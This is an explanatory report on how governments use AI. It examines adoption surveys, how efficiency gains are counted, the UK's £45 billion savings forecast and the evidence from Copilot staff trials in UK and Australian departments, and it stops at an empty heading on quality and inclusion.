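# Government use of AI for public services: benefits, implementation difficulties and the research still needed

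## What governments use AI for and how its gains are counted

Ministries, tax authorities, benefit agencies and local councils use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does things which normally take human intelligence, to draft documents, answer residents' questions, process applications and choose which firms or claims to check. Many hope to cope with rising demand without a matching rise in staff. The UK government shares this aim, according to the *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) from the National Audit Office, the UK's independent public spending watchdog. The National Audit Office adds that AI has not yet delivered the large financial savings promised, in government or in business.

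### The main uses

AI here refers to two rather different technologies. Generative AI produces content on request, usually text. Most generative tools run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of writing to continue a passage, and then trained further to follow instructions. A predictive model gives each new case a score that estimates how likely a particular outcome is. An agency trains it on past cases whose outcome is known, such as tax returns that auditors found to be honest or false.

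The two need different checks. An agency can compare a predictive model's scores with what inspectors later find, and count the false positives, the people or cases that the model flagged wrongly. A letter has no single correct version, so somebody has to read it and judge. Some tools sit in between. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions scans thousands of incoming letters with a tool named Whitemail, which takes in text but puts out a flag for people who may be at risk of harm, as Bowie (2026) describes in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*

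Office assistants are the most familiar generative AI tools. Officials use Microsoft's Copilot in their word processor and email program to shorten long reports or draft replies. Other tools transcribe and summarise meetings, such as those between probation officers and the people they supervise. Chatbots answer the public's questions on government websites. In Iceland, people can ask a chatbot named Askur on the government's central portal instead of phoning.

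AI can help process claims between the arrival of an application and the decision. Software might copy details from a form into the case system or flag documents that disagree. This leaves less typing for caseworkers, who help applicants or handle their files. An adjudicator still decides whether the claim meets the legal conditions.

Predictive models mostly help agencies decide where to use limited staff and money. If a food-safety office can visit only fifty of a city's five thousand restaurants this week, a model can rank them by the likelihood of a violation. Auditors in Brazil use a system named Alice that screens government purchases for signs of fraud or error and shows them where to look. A relief agency can rank villages by likely poverty when it doesn't have enough money to help all of them.

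### How widespread it is

*Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) is the newest comparison across countries, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It found that 35 of the 36 member countries with data used AI in at least one area of government. Between the 2023 and 2025 rounds of the survey, the share of countries using AI for internal processes rose from 70% to 86%, and the share using it in public services rose from 67% to 75%. Only about a third used it for policymaking or for oversight. About 64% used generative AI for at least one purpose, most often to help staff draft text and find information.

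These figures probably understate current use, since the data stop at the end of 2024. They also give little indication of how extensively each government uses AI, because a single chatbot is enough for a country to be counted as using it.

The United States did not take part in that survey, but its agencies publish a yearly inventory of AI "use cases", each an application of AI to a particular job. The 2025 edition, which the White House budget office released in April 2026, lists 3,611. Under the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), these include tools that agencies are still developing or buying. Brookings calculated in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that nearly 60% of the entries with a known stage were pilots or had not reached deployment. Agencies had already retired about 9% of the entries, as FedScoop reported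 in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence services.

The growth in federal AI use cases is harder to measure than their total number. Brookings put the increase from 2024 at 69%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) put it at 105% because it used an earlier 2024 count of 1,757, whereas the Brookings figure implies a base of about 2,130. Part of the increase also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to report research uses it had previously left out; its actual use had not changed much. NASA's added entries account for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase if the larger 2024 base is used.

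Inventories also don't show scale, since a program with ten users and a chatbot for a whole department each take up one line. Staff surveys help show how widely AI is used. In late 2025, 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year, up from 17% in mid-2023, as Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* for the polling firm Gallup. About half of those users, or 21% of all public-sector employees, used it daily or several times a week, compared with 25% of employees in private firms.

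Governments have been much slower to measure AI's effects than to adopt it. Only 10 of the OECD's 36 countries reported measuring any effect of their AI uses, financial or otherwise, though half said evidence of potential savings informed their decisions to adopt.

### From a quicker task to a better service

Governments claim three kinds of gain from AI. Cost savings mean a service needs less money. Workload relief means staff spend less time on a task, or find it less draining, whether or not the budget changes. Better allocation means the same inspectors, auditors or aid money go where they do more good.

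People often treat the first two as one gain, on the reasoning that time is money. Several steps lie between them:

1. A task takes less time.
2. The freed time goes to other useful work.
3. The service produces more, or produces something better.
4. The public gets a better service, or the government spends less.

If 1,000 caseworkers each save 20 minutes a day on their notes, the total is 333 hours, or the working day of about 45 people. But this does not free 45 people for other work, because each caseworker gains only 20 minutes, probably three or four at a time. The National Audit Office notes that a few minutes here and there rarely add up to a usable block of time, and that scattered gains do not translate neatly into savings for the whole organisation.

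Suppose the small time savings do add up and caseworkers prepare more files. If the same few adjudicators sign every decision, the extra files wait for them and the office issues no more decisions than before. Speeding up one step raises the output of the whole process only when that step was the bottleneck. If the office does issue more decisions, some may be worse and lead to appeals.

Each step from faster work to benefits needs its own evidence. Timing the task can show that note-taking got quicker. Records of how staff spend their day are needed to show where the saved time went, case counts to show that output rose, and waiting times, error rates or financial accounts to show that anyone benefited. The steps are similar for a predictive model that ranks kitchens for inspection. The model has to order the list better, inspectors have to follow it and find more violations by doing so,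 and kitchens have to become safer as a result.

### Efficiency, savings and cash

Government accountants faced this problem before AI. In *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025), HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, defines efficiency as spending less for the same or greater output, or getting more output for the same spending. It defines savings as cuts in planned spending with other causes, such as lower demand, a change of policy or a cancelled programme. Higher productivity alone does not count as efficiency either. If an office halves its staff and each remaining person handles 50% more calls, productivity rises but the office answers fewer calls.

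Gains also differ in whether they release cash. In one of the Treasury's examples, ten people in an office answer 100 queries an hour until a new IT system lets them answer 150. If all ten stay and answer 150, the public gets more service for the same budget. If the office keeps to 100 queries, it needs only about seven people and can spend less, which is called a cashable saving. The Treasury describes this as a choice. Installing the software does not by itself cut spending, and people who claim that a tool "saves" some number of millions usually assume that somebody will choose to spend less.

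The framework also requires a department to subtract the cost of the change, avoid shifting costs to another department or local government, maintain performance, and show that the gain recurs in later years. Few estimates of AI's benefits are checked against all these conditions.

UK departments reported £9.2 billion of efficiencies and £7.2 billion of savings for the financial year 2025-26, according to HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026). Technology and digital transformation, which includes such things as retiring old computer systems, appears to be the smallest category of efficiency, at £366 million or 4%. Its true share could be larger, because departments did not assign £2.4 billion of efficiencies to a specific category. They also supplied the figures themselves, without an independent audit.

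### Working out what AI caused

A service can improve for reasons unrelated to its new software. Impact evaluation is meant to separate the software's effects from those other causes. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) describes it as a systematic assessment of whether, how far, how and why a measure had its intended effects.

The central idea is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the tool. If calls to a tax office fall by 10% after a chatbot launches, but would have fallen by 8% anyway because the filing season was ending, the chatbot accounts for two of the ten percentage points. Nobody can observe the 8%, so evaluators have to estimate it, and most disputes about results are about that estimate.

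Evaluators usually measure an AI tool's effect by comparing the people or cases that use it with a control group of similar ones that don't. The difference between the groups is the estimated effect. Making the groups comparable is hard. When an office gives a new assistant to volunteers first, it compares enthusiasts with everyone else, so the result mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of enthusiasm.

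Randomisation deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the tool. In a large enough group, this spreads enthusiasm, experience and easy cases roughly evenly between those with the tool and those without. The UK guidance recommends such randomised controlled trials for new AI products, as Global Government Forum reported in *New guidance issued to help UK government departments evaluate AI's impact*. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, ran one with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland. Everyone first did a task without AI to establish a baseline. Staff were then randomly assigned to do the next task with or without a generative AI tool, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had used it. A trial like this gives firm evidence about the task it sets, but it does not measure what staff do with the time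 saved in their normal work.

Self-report means asking people what a tool did for them. It is cheap and reaches everyone, but it is the weakest of these methods because people have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. In its 2025 People Survey, which 343,961 people answered, the UK Civil Service (2026) asked staff how much time they thought AI tools had saved them. In the median organisation, 27% said an hour or more a week. The share was 57% at the department for science and technology, and 22% at both the tax authority and the benefits department, where far more of the work is dealing with the public.

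The Irish trial also relied on self-report, since participants in both groups recorded their own completion times. But the saving was calculated by comparing the two groups' times, so nobody had to guess it.

### Why a public body is a harder case than a firm

Much of the early research on AI and productivity comes from private companies and only partly applies to government. Fitzpatrick and Kelly's team note that public bodies have to balance efficiency against the quality and resilience of their decisions, often where no single answer is correct. Public bodies also have legal obligations that a shop does not. Heloise Dunlop, a researcher at the Institute for Government, a British think tank, told Bowie that government must be able to explain how and why it made a decision, and that generative AI makes this much harder to guarantee. If staff have to reconstruct and document what the tool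 did, that work takes up some of the time the tool saved.

A bank's customers can leave if its chatbot is useless, and the loss shows up in its revenue. But someone whose disability claim is wrongly refused has no other agency to apply to. The error may lead to an appeal or a complaint, or to hardship that no official record captures. Most public services also have no price that would show what they are worth to the people who use them. HM Treasury's framework, for example, treats a quicker answer to a query as a real benefit that departments cannot put into figures.

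Estimates of AI's gains can leave out administrative burden, which is the learning, paperwork and stress involved in dealing with government. This burden falls on the public, so it appears in no department's budget. An agency that replaces its phone line with a poor chatbot may record a saving even though applicants lose more hours than staff gain. A good chatbot can reduce the burden, for example by sparing people a form they would have given up on.

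Making public services easier to use can increase government spending. The National Audit Office expects legitimate demand to grow as services become easier to reach. A senior official who has run AI programmes in several departments, and who spoke to Bowie under a pseudonym, argued that budgets have always quietly relied on people not claiming what they qualify for. If that is right, a benefits office that improves its service with AI could pay out more money as a result.

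## Projections of what AI could save

The largest figures for AI's benefits in government are forecasts. Officials and researchers calculate them before most public bodies have used the tools, so the figures are based on assumed rather than observed gains.

### How a forecast is built

Most forecasts follow the same steps:

1. List the work, either as tasks (checking an address) or as transactions (one passport application).
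2. Judge whether AI could do each item, or help a person do it.
3. Multiply the items that pass by how often they occur, or by how long staff spend on them.
4. Assume how much of that time AI would save.
5. Convert the hours into posts or money.

The second step estimates what economists call exposure, the share of work that a technology could affect. The idea comes from research on computers and jobs, in which economists split each occupation into tasks and counted the routine ones, reasoning that programmers can write rules for repetitive work more easily than for work that needs judgement.

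Forecasters usually have better evidence for exposure than for the time AI would save or what that time is worth. They might take the time saved from a staff trial, such as the 26 minutes a day that UK officials estimated they saved with Microsoft's Copilot, or they might pick a round number. To convert hours into money, they often assume that staff will put all the freed time to good use.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff who cost £50,000 each, or £50 million a year, and they spend 40% of their time, worth £20 million, on tasks that AI could help with. If AI halves the time these tasks take, it frees £10 million of staff time. If staff use 80% of that time productively, the gain is £8 million. The table shows the gain if the time saved, the share used productively, or both are half as large.

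| Case | Time exposed to AI | Time saved on exposed tasks | Freed time put to use | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 40% | 50% | 80% | £8 million |
| Half the time saved | 40% | 25% | 80% | £4 million |
| Half the freed time used | 40% | 50% | 40% | £4 million |
| Both halved | 40% | 25% | 40% | £2 million |

In all four cases, the agency could truthfully say that AI can support 40% of its work. The cost of the software could also use up much of a £2 million gain.

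### Counting 143 million transactions

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has published a forecast and most of the calculations behind it. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) listed 377 services that UK central government offers online and estimated that these handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of those are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, many made automatically by roadside cameras. The team therefore focused on 201 services in which officials must make a decision, such as granting a licence, which handle about 143 million transactions a year.

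For each service, at least one researcher read the official guidance, followed the steps of an application, and inferred what officials would have to do to process it. The researchers then picked matching tasks from an international list of 193, which they had sorted into routine and non-routine using earlier research. The most common tasks were recording and filing information and checking that it was accurate. The researchers called a service highly automatable if at least three quarters of its tasks were routine. Of the 201 services, 149 met this threshold, and these handled 84% of the 143 million transactions.

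Saving one minute on each of those 120 million transactions would free about 2 million hours, or roughly 1,200 working years. That is the time of about a quarter of 1% of a civil service of 500,000. The one-minute figure is an illustration, since the researchers did not time any transactions. Saving ten minutes would free 12,000 working years, and saving ten seconds would free 200.

The score also counts tasks and ignores how long they take. If an official spends one minute on each of six filing tasks for a disability claim and then two hours weighing the medical evidence, the service scores 86% because six of the seven tasks are routine. It counts as highly automatable, although 95% of the official's time goes on judgement.

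Straub and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They did not work with the departments that run the services, and they had no measure of how much routine work was already automated, which probably makes the remaining opportunity look larger than it is. Other choices make it look smaller, because the count excludes councils, the police and the health service and includes only the transactions that start a service. For example, it includes about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but none of the work on almost 1.4 million existing claims.

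Defenders of these estimates can reasonably argue that they show governments where to look for savings. In this study, about 70 services whose tasks were at least 90% routine handled some 90 million transactions, so a government could start with those. Driving and education services scored high, and benefits and childcare scored low. A few filing and checking tasks each appeared in more than 100 services. Because departments often replace or restructure services, the researchers recommend automating these shared procedures rather than one service at a time. This advice does not depend on whether automation saves one minute per transaction or ten. Jonathan Bright, one of the researchers, argued in Computer Weekly's *Turing Institute* that saving even one minute per transaction would justify the investment, though accurate automation would take a lot of work. His claim depends on whether automation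 does save that minute and on what it costs.

### What it means to support 41% of working time

A later Turing study, *Mapping the Potential* (Hashem, Bright and colleagues, 2025), dealt with the problem of counting tasks by measuring time instead. It used a pilot survey by the Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistics agency, in which public employees recorded their activities, at work and outside it, in an online diary over two 24-hour periods (Nguyen, 2025, *Working time in the public sector*). According to a summary by AOC, a Catalan public body for digital government, the researchers compared the work activities with what generative AI could do at the time and calculated the average time spent on each. They estimated that generative AI could support about 41% of public-sector working time, with the most potential in administrative and routine tasks (Werner, 2025, *Report Finds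 Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*).

The diaries provide a firmer estimate than the count of transactions because they give a two-hour task more weight than a one-minute task. But this is still an estimate of exposure, meaning how much work AI can support, rather than of time saved. The 41% includes the work of a clerk whose forms are now filled in automatically, which saves time, but also that of a teacher who drafts a lesson plan with a chatbot and then spends as long correcting it as writing it would have taken.

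AI systems have improved a good deal since the study, so the share of work exposed to AI is probably higher today. Savings may not have risen with it, because they also depend on how much checking the output needs and what staff do with the time saved.

### The £45 billion a year

The best-known UK forecast is far larger. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (January 2025) estimated that the public sector was missing out on more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4–7% of its spending.

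The review's £45 billion figure is for "full potential digitisation", of which AI is only a part, though people often quote it as the gain from AI. In one of the review's examples, people can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes, but caseworkers then have to retype the answers into several old systems. Linking the systems would remove that work without AI. Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant, told members of Parliament that AI had "become synonymous with savings" when ordinary digital processes and better design could also produce them. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* covered this hearing and the method behind the £45 billion figure.

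Feryal Clark, then minister for AI and digital government, divided the review's "over £45 billion" into three parts in a note to Parliament's science committee. Simplifying and automating service delivery would bring £36 billion, moving services to cheaper online channels £4 billion, and reducing fraud and error £6 billion.

The £45 billion estimate came from an internal analysis by the Central Digital and Data Office, a government unit that later became part of the Government Digital Service. According to Clark's note, officials analysed central government, the health service and the police, then scaled up the results to the whole public sector. Baroness Jones, another minister, described a narrower analysis, covering only the Civil Service, that was scaled up and combined with case studies. Her written answer is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), an online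 record of parliamentary questions. In both accounts, part of the total depends on assuming that schools and councils could save time at a similar rate to the bodies officials had studied. This is a big assumption, because a teacher's work has little in common with a tax official's.

Clark's note gave a range of £36 billion to £72 billion, with the lower figure as the cautious estimate. With the higher figure, the three parts total £82 billion, about 1.8 times the £46 billion total with the lower one. The top of the review's 4–7% range is also about 1.8 times the bottom, so the range probably reflects the same two cases. Both cases estimate the maximum potential benefit, so the £36 billion is a cautious estimate of that maximum, not a prediction of the likely result.

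Three things that a budget would need are missing:

- **A date.** Clark's note gave no timeframe beyond "the long term".
- **A cost.** Jones told Parliament that the savings would need substantial investment, and that officials were still working out how much.
- **A cashable share.** Jones called it "sizable" but did not put a number on it.

The Treasury did not include the £45 billion in its 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. When an MP asked why, a Treasury minister replied that it was a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). But the UK government's press release had described the figure as more than enough to run every primary school in the country for a year, which readers would naturally take to mean money the government could spend.

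Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She expected some large, easy gains at the start that would not depend on replacing old systems, then a long tail of projects where a year and a half of investment might save 1%, using people who could be doing something else. The committee was harsher in *Rewiring the state* (2026), which named hype as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the £45 billion projection as its example. It argued that such projections undermine the government's credibility, demoralise civil servants and teach them that over-optimism is rewarded.

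Gilbert's long tail matters because costs come before savings. *10 Year Efficiency Projections* (2025), from the Office for Value for Money, a unit the UK government set up to improve efficiency, subtracts the investment from the gain. One programme it covers would improve the UK tax authority's digital services, partly with AI that predicts which taxpayers might not comply. The authority would invest £605 million over four years and gain £678 million over ten, a net gain of £73 million. The yearly figures add up to a small net loss after nine years and a net gain only in the tenth. If the gross gains were 11% lower than planned, the programme would not pay for itself within the decade.

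Nobody can do this subtraction for the £45 billion because the government doesn't publish what each department and public body spends on digital transformation each year. It told the committee that its financial systems don't allow this, as UK Parliament reported in *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

### What departments have reported since

Departments reported £16 billion of efficiencies and savings for 2025-26, according to an October 2026 HM Treasury release. That is 4.1% of their day-to-day budgets, about twice the government's 2% target. Health accounted for £10.3 billion, and all other departments together for about £6 billion.

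The release does not attribute any particular sum to AI. It has no category for AI, and none of its examples of efficiency gains is an AI project. They include £2 million from energy-saving light bulbs in health service buildings and £42 million from central control of publicity spending. The example most like the savings in the £45 billion forecast is a £24 million gain reported by the Department for Work and Pensions, which improved its online services so that fewer people needed to phone. The forecast for moving services online across the public sector is £4 billion a year.

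The £366 million that departments reported for technology and digital transformation is less than 1% of the £45 billion forecast. The comparison is rough because the forecast has no date, covers far more than one year of departmental change, extends to councils and includes gains that don't free up cash. Departments probably also reported some digital work under other categories, since the largest, "policy and service redesign" (£2.6 billion), can include digital changes to a process.

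The figures are unaudited, and each department sets its own baseline. About 80% of the uncategorised efficiencies came from the health service in England, which reported a single total, so the release doesn't show whether software, staffing or better contracts produced them. In *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* (October 2026), the Institute for Government called on the chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government did.

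A broader measure is the productivity of public services, which compares their output with the resources they use. It rose by 0.6% in 2025, according to HM Treasury's annual report. That figure reflects all changes in public services that year, so it can't isolate the effect of AI either.

The government has nevertheless built large efficiency gains into its budgets. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British economic research institute, the 2025 Spending Review planned for gains of almost £14 billion a year by 2028-29, including £9 billion from the health service. Before the autumn 2026 Budget, the institute's Olly Harvey-Rich urged the government in *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions* to concentrate on delivering departments' existing plans before seeking more savings.

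## Staff trials of AI office assistants

Forecasts of what AI could save depend on an assumption about how much time it saves, which often comes from a staff trial. A department gives some of its staff an AI assistant for a few months and then asks them how much time they saved. The main UK and Australian trials tested the 2024 and early 2025 versions of Microsoft's Copilot. AI models have improved a great deal since, so the results are a dated guide to what an assistant can do. Better models would not by themselves solve the problem of measuring the savings.

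### Where the 26 minutes came from

In the largest trial, 12 UK organisations, including the tax authority, the Home Office and the Welsh Government, gave Copilot to 20,000 staff from 30 September to 31 December 2024. At least two of the 12 gave most of their licences to volunteers or people nominated by colleagues.

The headline result of the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) was an average saving of 26 minutes a day per user. The figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial, which 7,115 people answered, about 36% of licence holders. One question asked how much time Copilot saved on an average day and offered bands from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts replaced each answer with the midpoint of its band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and took the average.

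Nobody timed any work, so every answer depends on a guess about how long the day would have taken without Copilot. A long report that Copilot summarised in seconds is probably easier to remember than ten minutes spent rewording a request. People may also overstate the time saved. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), analysts at one of the 12 organisations warned that enthusiasm, or a wish to keep the licence, may have influenced such answers.

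The survey probably also over-represented keen users. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. Other factors biased the results downwards. The 60-minute cap lowered the average, and late licences and the Christmas holidays left some people with little time to learn the tool.

Reported time savings varied widely around the average. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving more than half an hour. Respondents reported the largest savings on drafting documents (24 minutes) and much smaller savings on communication tasks such as scheduling meetings (9 minutes). Policy staff benefited less from Copilot because it handled nuance badly, especially when sources disagreed.

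### From 26 minutes to 1,130 people

The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, a press release of June 2025, turned the 26 minutes into "nearly 2 weeks" a year for each person, and then into a full year's work for 1,130 people. The published totals imply this arithmetic:

1. An official who saves 26 minutes on each of about 225 working days saves 97.5 hours a year, or 13 days of seven and a half hours.
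2. If all 20,000 participants do this, they save 260,000 days a year.
3. At about 230 working days per person, that equals the working year of 1,130 people.

Officials work five days a week, so thirteen days is 2.6 working weeks. The slogan understates the estimate because it uses calendar weeks, which gives almost two.

The calculation behind the larger number, 1,130 people, assumes that the time savings people reported after three months would hold on every working day of the year. It also assumes that all 20,000 staff saved as much as the average of the 7,115 who answered. If only those who answered saved 13 days each, the total falls to about 400 people. If everyone else saved half as much, it is about 770.

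The last step also pools scattered minutes from different people, which rarely add up to usable time. The calculation does not subtract the cost of licences, training or support either.

The Government Digital Service was more careful than the press release. It advised readers to weigh self-reported savings against other research on their actual value, and said it could not tell how staff had spent the time saved. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2025) nevertheless described the trial as using "a robust methodology".

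### The business department's diaries

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, studied how its own staff used their licences. According to its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, balanced by grade and part of the department. In November 2024 it asked everyone with a licence to keep a diary for a week. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

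The diary still relied on guesswork, but it is easier to guess the time saved on one task this week than on a typical day. Staff also recorded whether they used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task without it. If an official spent 20 minutes making an image with Copilot and thought it would have taken two hours by hand, the reported saving was 100 minutes. If the official then discarded the image, or made it only because the tool was there, the department counted a loss of 20 minutes instead.

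The table shows the average minutes saved per task before and after these corrections, converted from the department's figures in tenths of an hour.

| Task | As reported | Unused results counted as a loss | Extra tasks also counted as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 90 | 84 | 78 |
| Summarising research | 96 | 84 | 48 |
| Meeting notes | 72 | 66 | 42 |
| Data analysis | 120 | 102 | 36 |
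| Brainstorming | 126 | 96 | 30 |
| Writing an email | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Presentations | 48 | 18 | 0 |
| Generating images | 90 | 18 | −30 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −30 | −36 |

Multiplying the average saving for each type of task by the number of times it appears in the diaries gives a total of roughly 1,400 hours as reported and 610 after the corrections. The correction for extra tasks may be too harsh, since it treats them as worthless. A summary that a busy official would not have written without the assistant could still improve a decision.

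This leaves about two hours a week for each person who kept a diary, or 24 minutes a working day. That is close to the cross-government figure of 26 minutes, although the methods differ.

Only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary, and volunteers were roughly twice as likely to return one as people picked at random. Microsoft's usage records, which cover all licence holders, show modest use. About 30% used Copilot on a given working day, and the average person took 72 actions with it over the pilot, or just over one per working day. If those who returned no usable diary saved no time, the average saving across all licence holders falls to about 8 minutes a day.

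### Why saved minutes may not raise output

The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that these savings had made anyone more productive. Six colleagues without licences, whom it questioned as a control group, had not noticed any improvement either. This finding is compatible with the 26-minute saving, partly because the department collected little data on productivity, which it says was not a key aim. The finding therefore leaves open whether output rose.

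Output might also rise by less than the reported minutes suggest, partly because of how people use the saved time. Some interviewees said they moved on to more strategic work, while others attended training or took a lunchtime walk. A walk may well be good for the official, but it doesn't add to the department's output, and nobody recorded how common each choice was.

Staff also have to check Copilot's output for errors. When asked whether Copilot had ever presented false or misleading information as fact, 22% of diary-keepers said yes, 43% said no, and most of the rest were unsure or skipped the question. The true rate could be higher, because people can only report the errors they notice. People may also remember how quickly Copilot wrote a draft but forget the time they spent correcting it. For presentations, they said checking took longer with Copilot in 30% of cases. Some interviewees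 skipped thorough checks when they did not plan to share the result, which saves time at first but may take more time later.

To check the diary findings, the department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users took under 13 minutes to summarise two reports, compared with almost 42 minutes for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. They made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but these scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for slides made without Copilot. In Excel, Copilot users were both slower and less accurate. Emails took both groups about the same time.

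The department concluded that bias had little effect on its time savings because the observed tasks showed similar trends. This overstates the agreement, because the diaries recorded a saving on data analysis, while the observed users lost time on it. Each comparison also had only two or three people on each side, so one unusually slow or skilled person could have produced any of these differences.

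### A comparison group at the benefits department

Neither the cross-government survey nor the diaries compared users with a large group of people who had no licence. The Department for Work and Pensions tried to do this. Between October 2024 and March 2025 it gave Copilot to 3,549 head-office staff who volunteered or were nominated, on a first-come, first-served basis. The department says Jobcentre and other frontline staff got no access, but this is hard to reconcile with the government's press release, which quotes one of the department's work coaches as a participant.

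In early 2025 the department surveyed Copilot users and a random sample of non-users with a similar mix of grades and business areas. It received answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users. The survey asked both groups how much time they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. The department then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to work out how much of the difference between the groups was due to Copilot.

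The estimated saving of 19 minutes a day depends heavily on the analysts' decision to adjust for how interested people were in AI. Without that adjustment, but still accounting for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health, the estimate was 10 to 12 minutes. The analysts reasoned that enthusiasts tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, so comparing them with less enthusiastic colleagues understates the saving. This is plausible, but the department asked people about their earlier interest after they had used Copilot for months. The department acknowledges that a good experience with the tool could have changed what they remembered.

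The 19 minutes is the average daily saving on each of the eight tasks, not the total. Savings ranged from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 minutes for searches, and together they add up to 155 minutes a day, about a third of a working day. Users' estimates of their total saving were much lower. About 27% said they saved less than half an hour, 33% half an hour to an hour, and 30% more than an hour. The cross-government trial's method, which takes the midpoint of each range and counts answers over an hour as 60 minutes, gives an average of about 37 minutes.

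The 19-minute and 26-minute figures measure different things, so the benefits department's result is not a more cautious estimate of the same saving. It does show that Copilot users reported spending less time on routine tasks than similar colleagues did, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Coding assistants

The largest reported savings came from programmers. AI coding assistants suggest lines of code as a person types and answer questions about existing code. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) describes how public bodies could give staff GitHub Copilot or Google's Gemini Code Assist from November 2024 to February 2025. They assigned about 1,900 licences, and staff activated about 1,270 of them, so the measurements exclude people who never activated the tool.

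The results come from 424 survey responses across 31 departments. Users estimated their daily saving on a scale from 0 to 120 minutes, and the average was 56 minutes. Of this, they attributed 24 minutes to writing code or analysis, 21 to reviewing it and 10 to learning. The service warns that these categories may overlap, so users may have counted some time twice.

The service converts the 56 minutes into 28 working days a year, assuming a 37-hour week, five weeks of leave, and that respondents are typical of all the government's technical staff. Because 73% of respondents had at least five years' coding experience, the trial offers little evidence about beginners.

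Usage records for GitHub Copilot show that, on average, 418 of its 1,100 licence holders were active each day, and that users accepted 15.8% of the lines of code it suggested. Only 39% of those surveyed said they had committed the assistant's code (saved it to a project's official record). An assistant can save time in other ways, such as by explaining an error message that would otherwise take half an hour to look up, but users still have to read most of the suggestions they reject. These figures therefore neither confirm nor rule out a saving of 56 minutes.

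These figures have become outdated faster than those for office work. The service noted that the tools were changing quickly even during the trial, and coding assistants are now used for much longer tasks than the versions it tested.

### Managers' views and the break-even point

Australia's whole-of-government trial of Copilot, which ran in more than 50 agencies from January to June 2024, surveyed managers as well as users. According to *Evaluation findings*, the summary of its results, 69% of those who answered the final survey said that Copilot made them faster, and 61% said that it improved their work. Users estimated that they saved around an hour a day each on summarising, writing first drafts and searching for information. These estimates are probably an upper limit, because they assume that people do each task every day. About 65% of managers reported higher productivity in their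 teams, but this evidence is weakened because 61% of managers also said that they could not confidently recognise Copilot's work.

The Treasury, Australia's finance ministry, tested Copilot for 14 weeks from May to August 2024 with 218 staff who had applied to take part. Its *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) reports that, of the 49 managers who answered a survey, 59% saw no change in their team's efficiency and 80% saw no change in how promptly it delivered work.

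The Treasury also surveyed participants before the trial. Among 100 people who answered both surveys, 85% had expected Copilot to speed up their work, and 49% said afterwards that it had. The evaluators suspected that disappointed users were less likely to answer, which would make the 49% figure too high. Part of the disappointment came from the Treasury's security rules, which cut Copilot off from most outside information.

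The Treasury calculated how much time Copilot would have to save to pay for its licence, but did not measure time savings. It divided the weekly price of the licence by the cost of a minute of an official's time. For an official at the APS6 grade, in the middle of the Australian public service, the break-even point was about 13 minutes a week, or about ten hours over a working year of 46 weeks.

Someone who saves 26 minutes a day saves 130 minutes a week, ten times what is needed to cover the price of the licence. The time saved would therefore cover the price even if users had greatly exaggerated it, which is a reasonable argument for buying the tool on weak evidence. The Treasury concluded that the benefits would probably offset the licence costs.

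The calculation, however, leaves out unused licences and the time staff spend preparing and learning to use Copilot. Participants had to attend an information session, check the access permissions on their files and pass a test. A Microsoft representative also told the Treasury that learning to use Copilot well takes up to 12 weeks. If an official spends four hours on all this, saving 13 minutes a week would take about 18 weeks to make up the time. If half the licences go unused, each active user has to save 26 minutes a week instead of 13.

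The gain is also not a cashable saving. The department has to pay for the licence, while the 13 minutes are staff time. The calculation values that time at the official's full rate of pay, assuming that all of it goes to more valuable work.

### Quality, job satisfaction and inclusion

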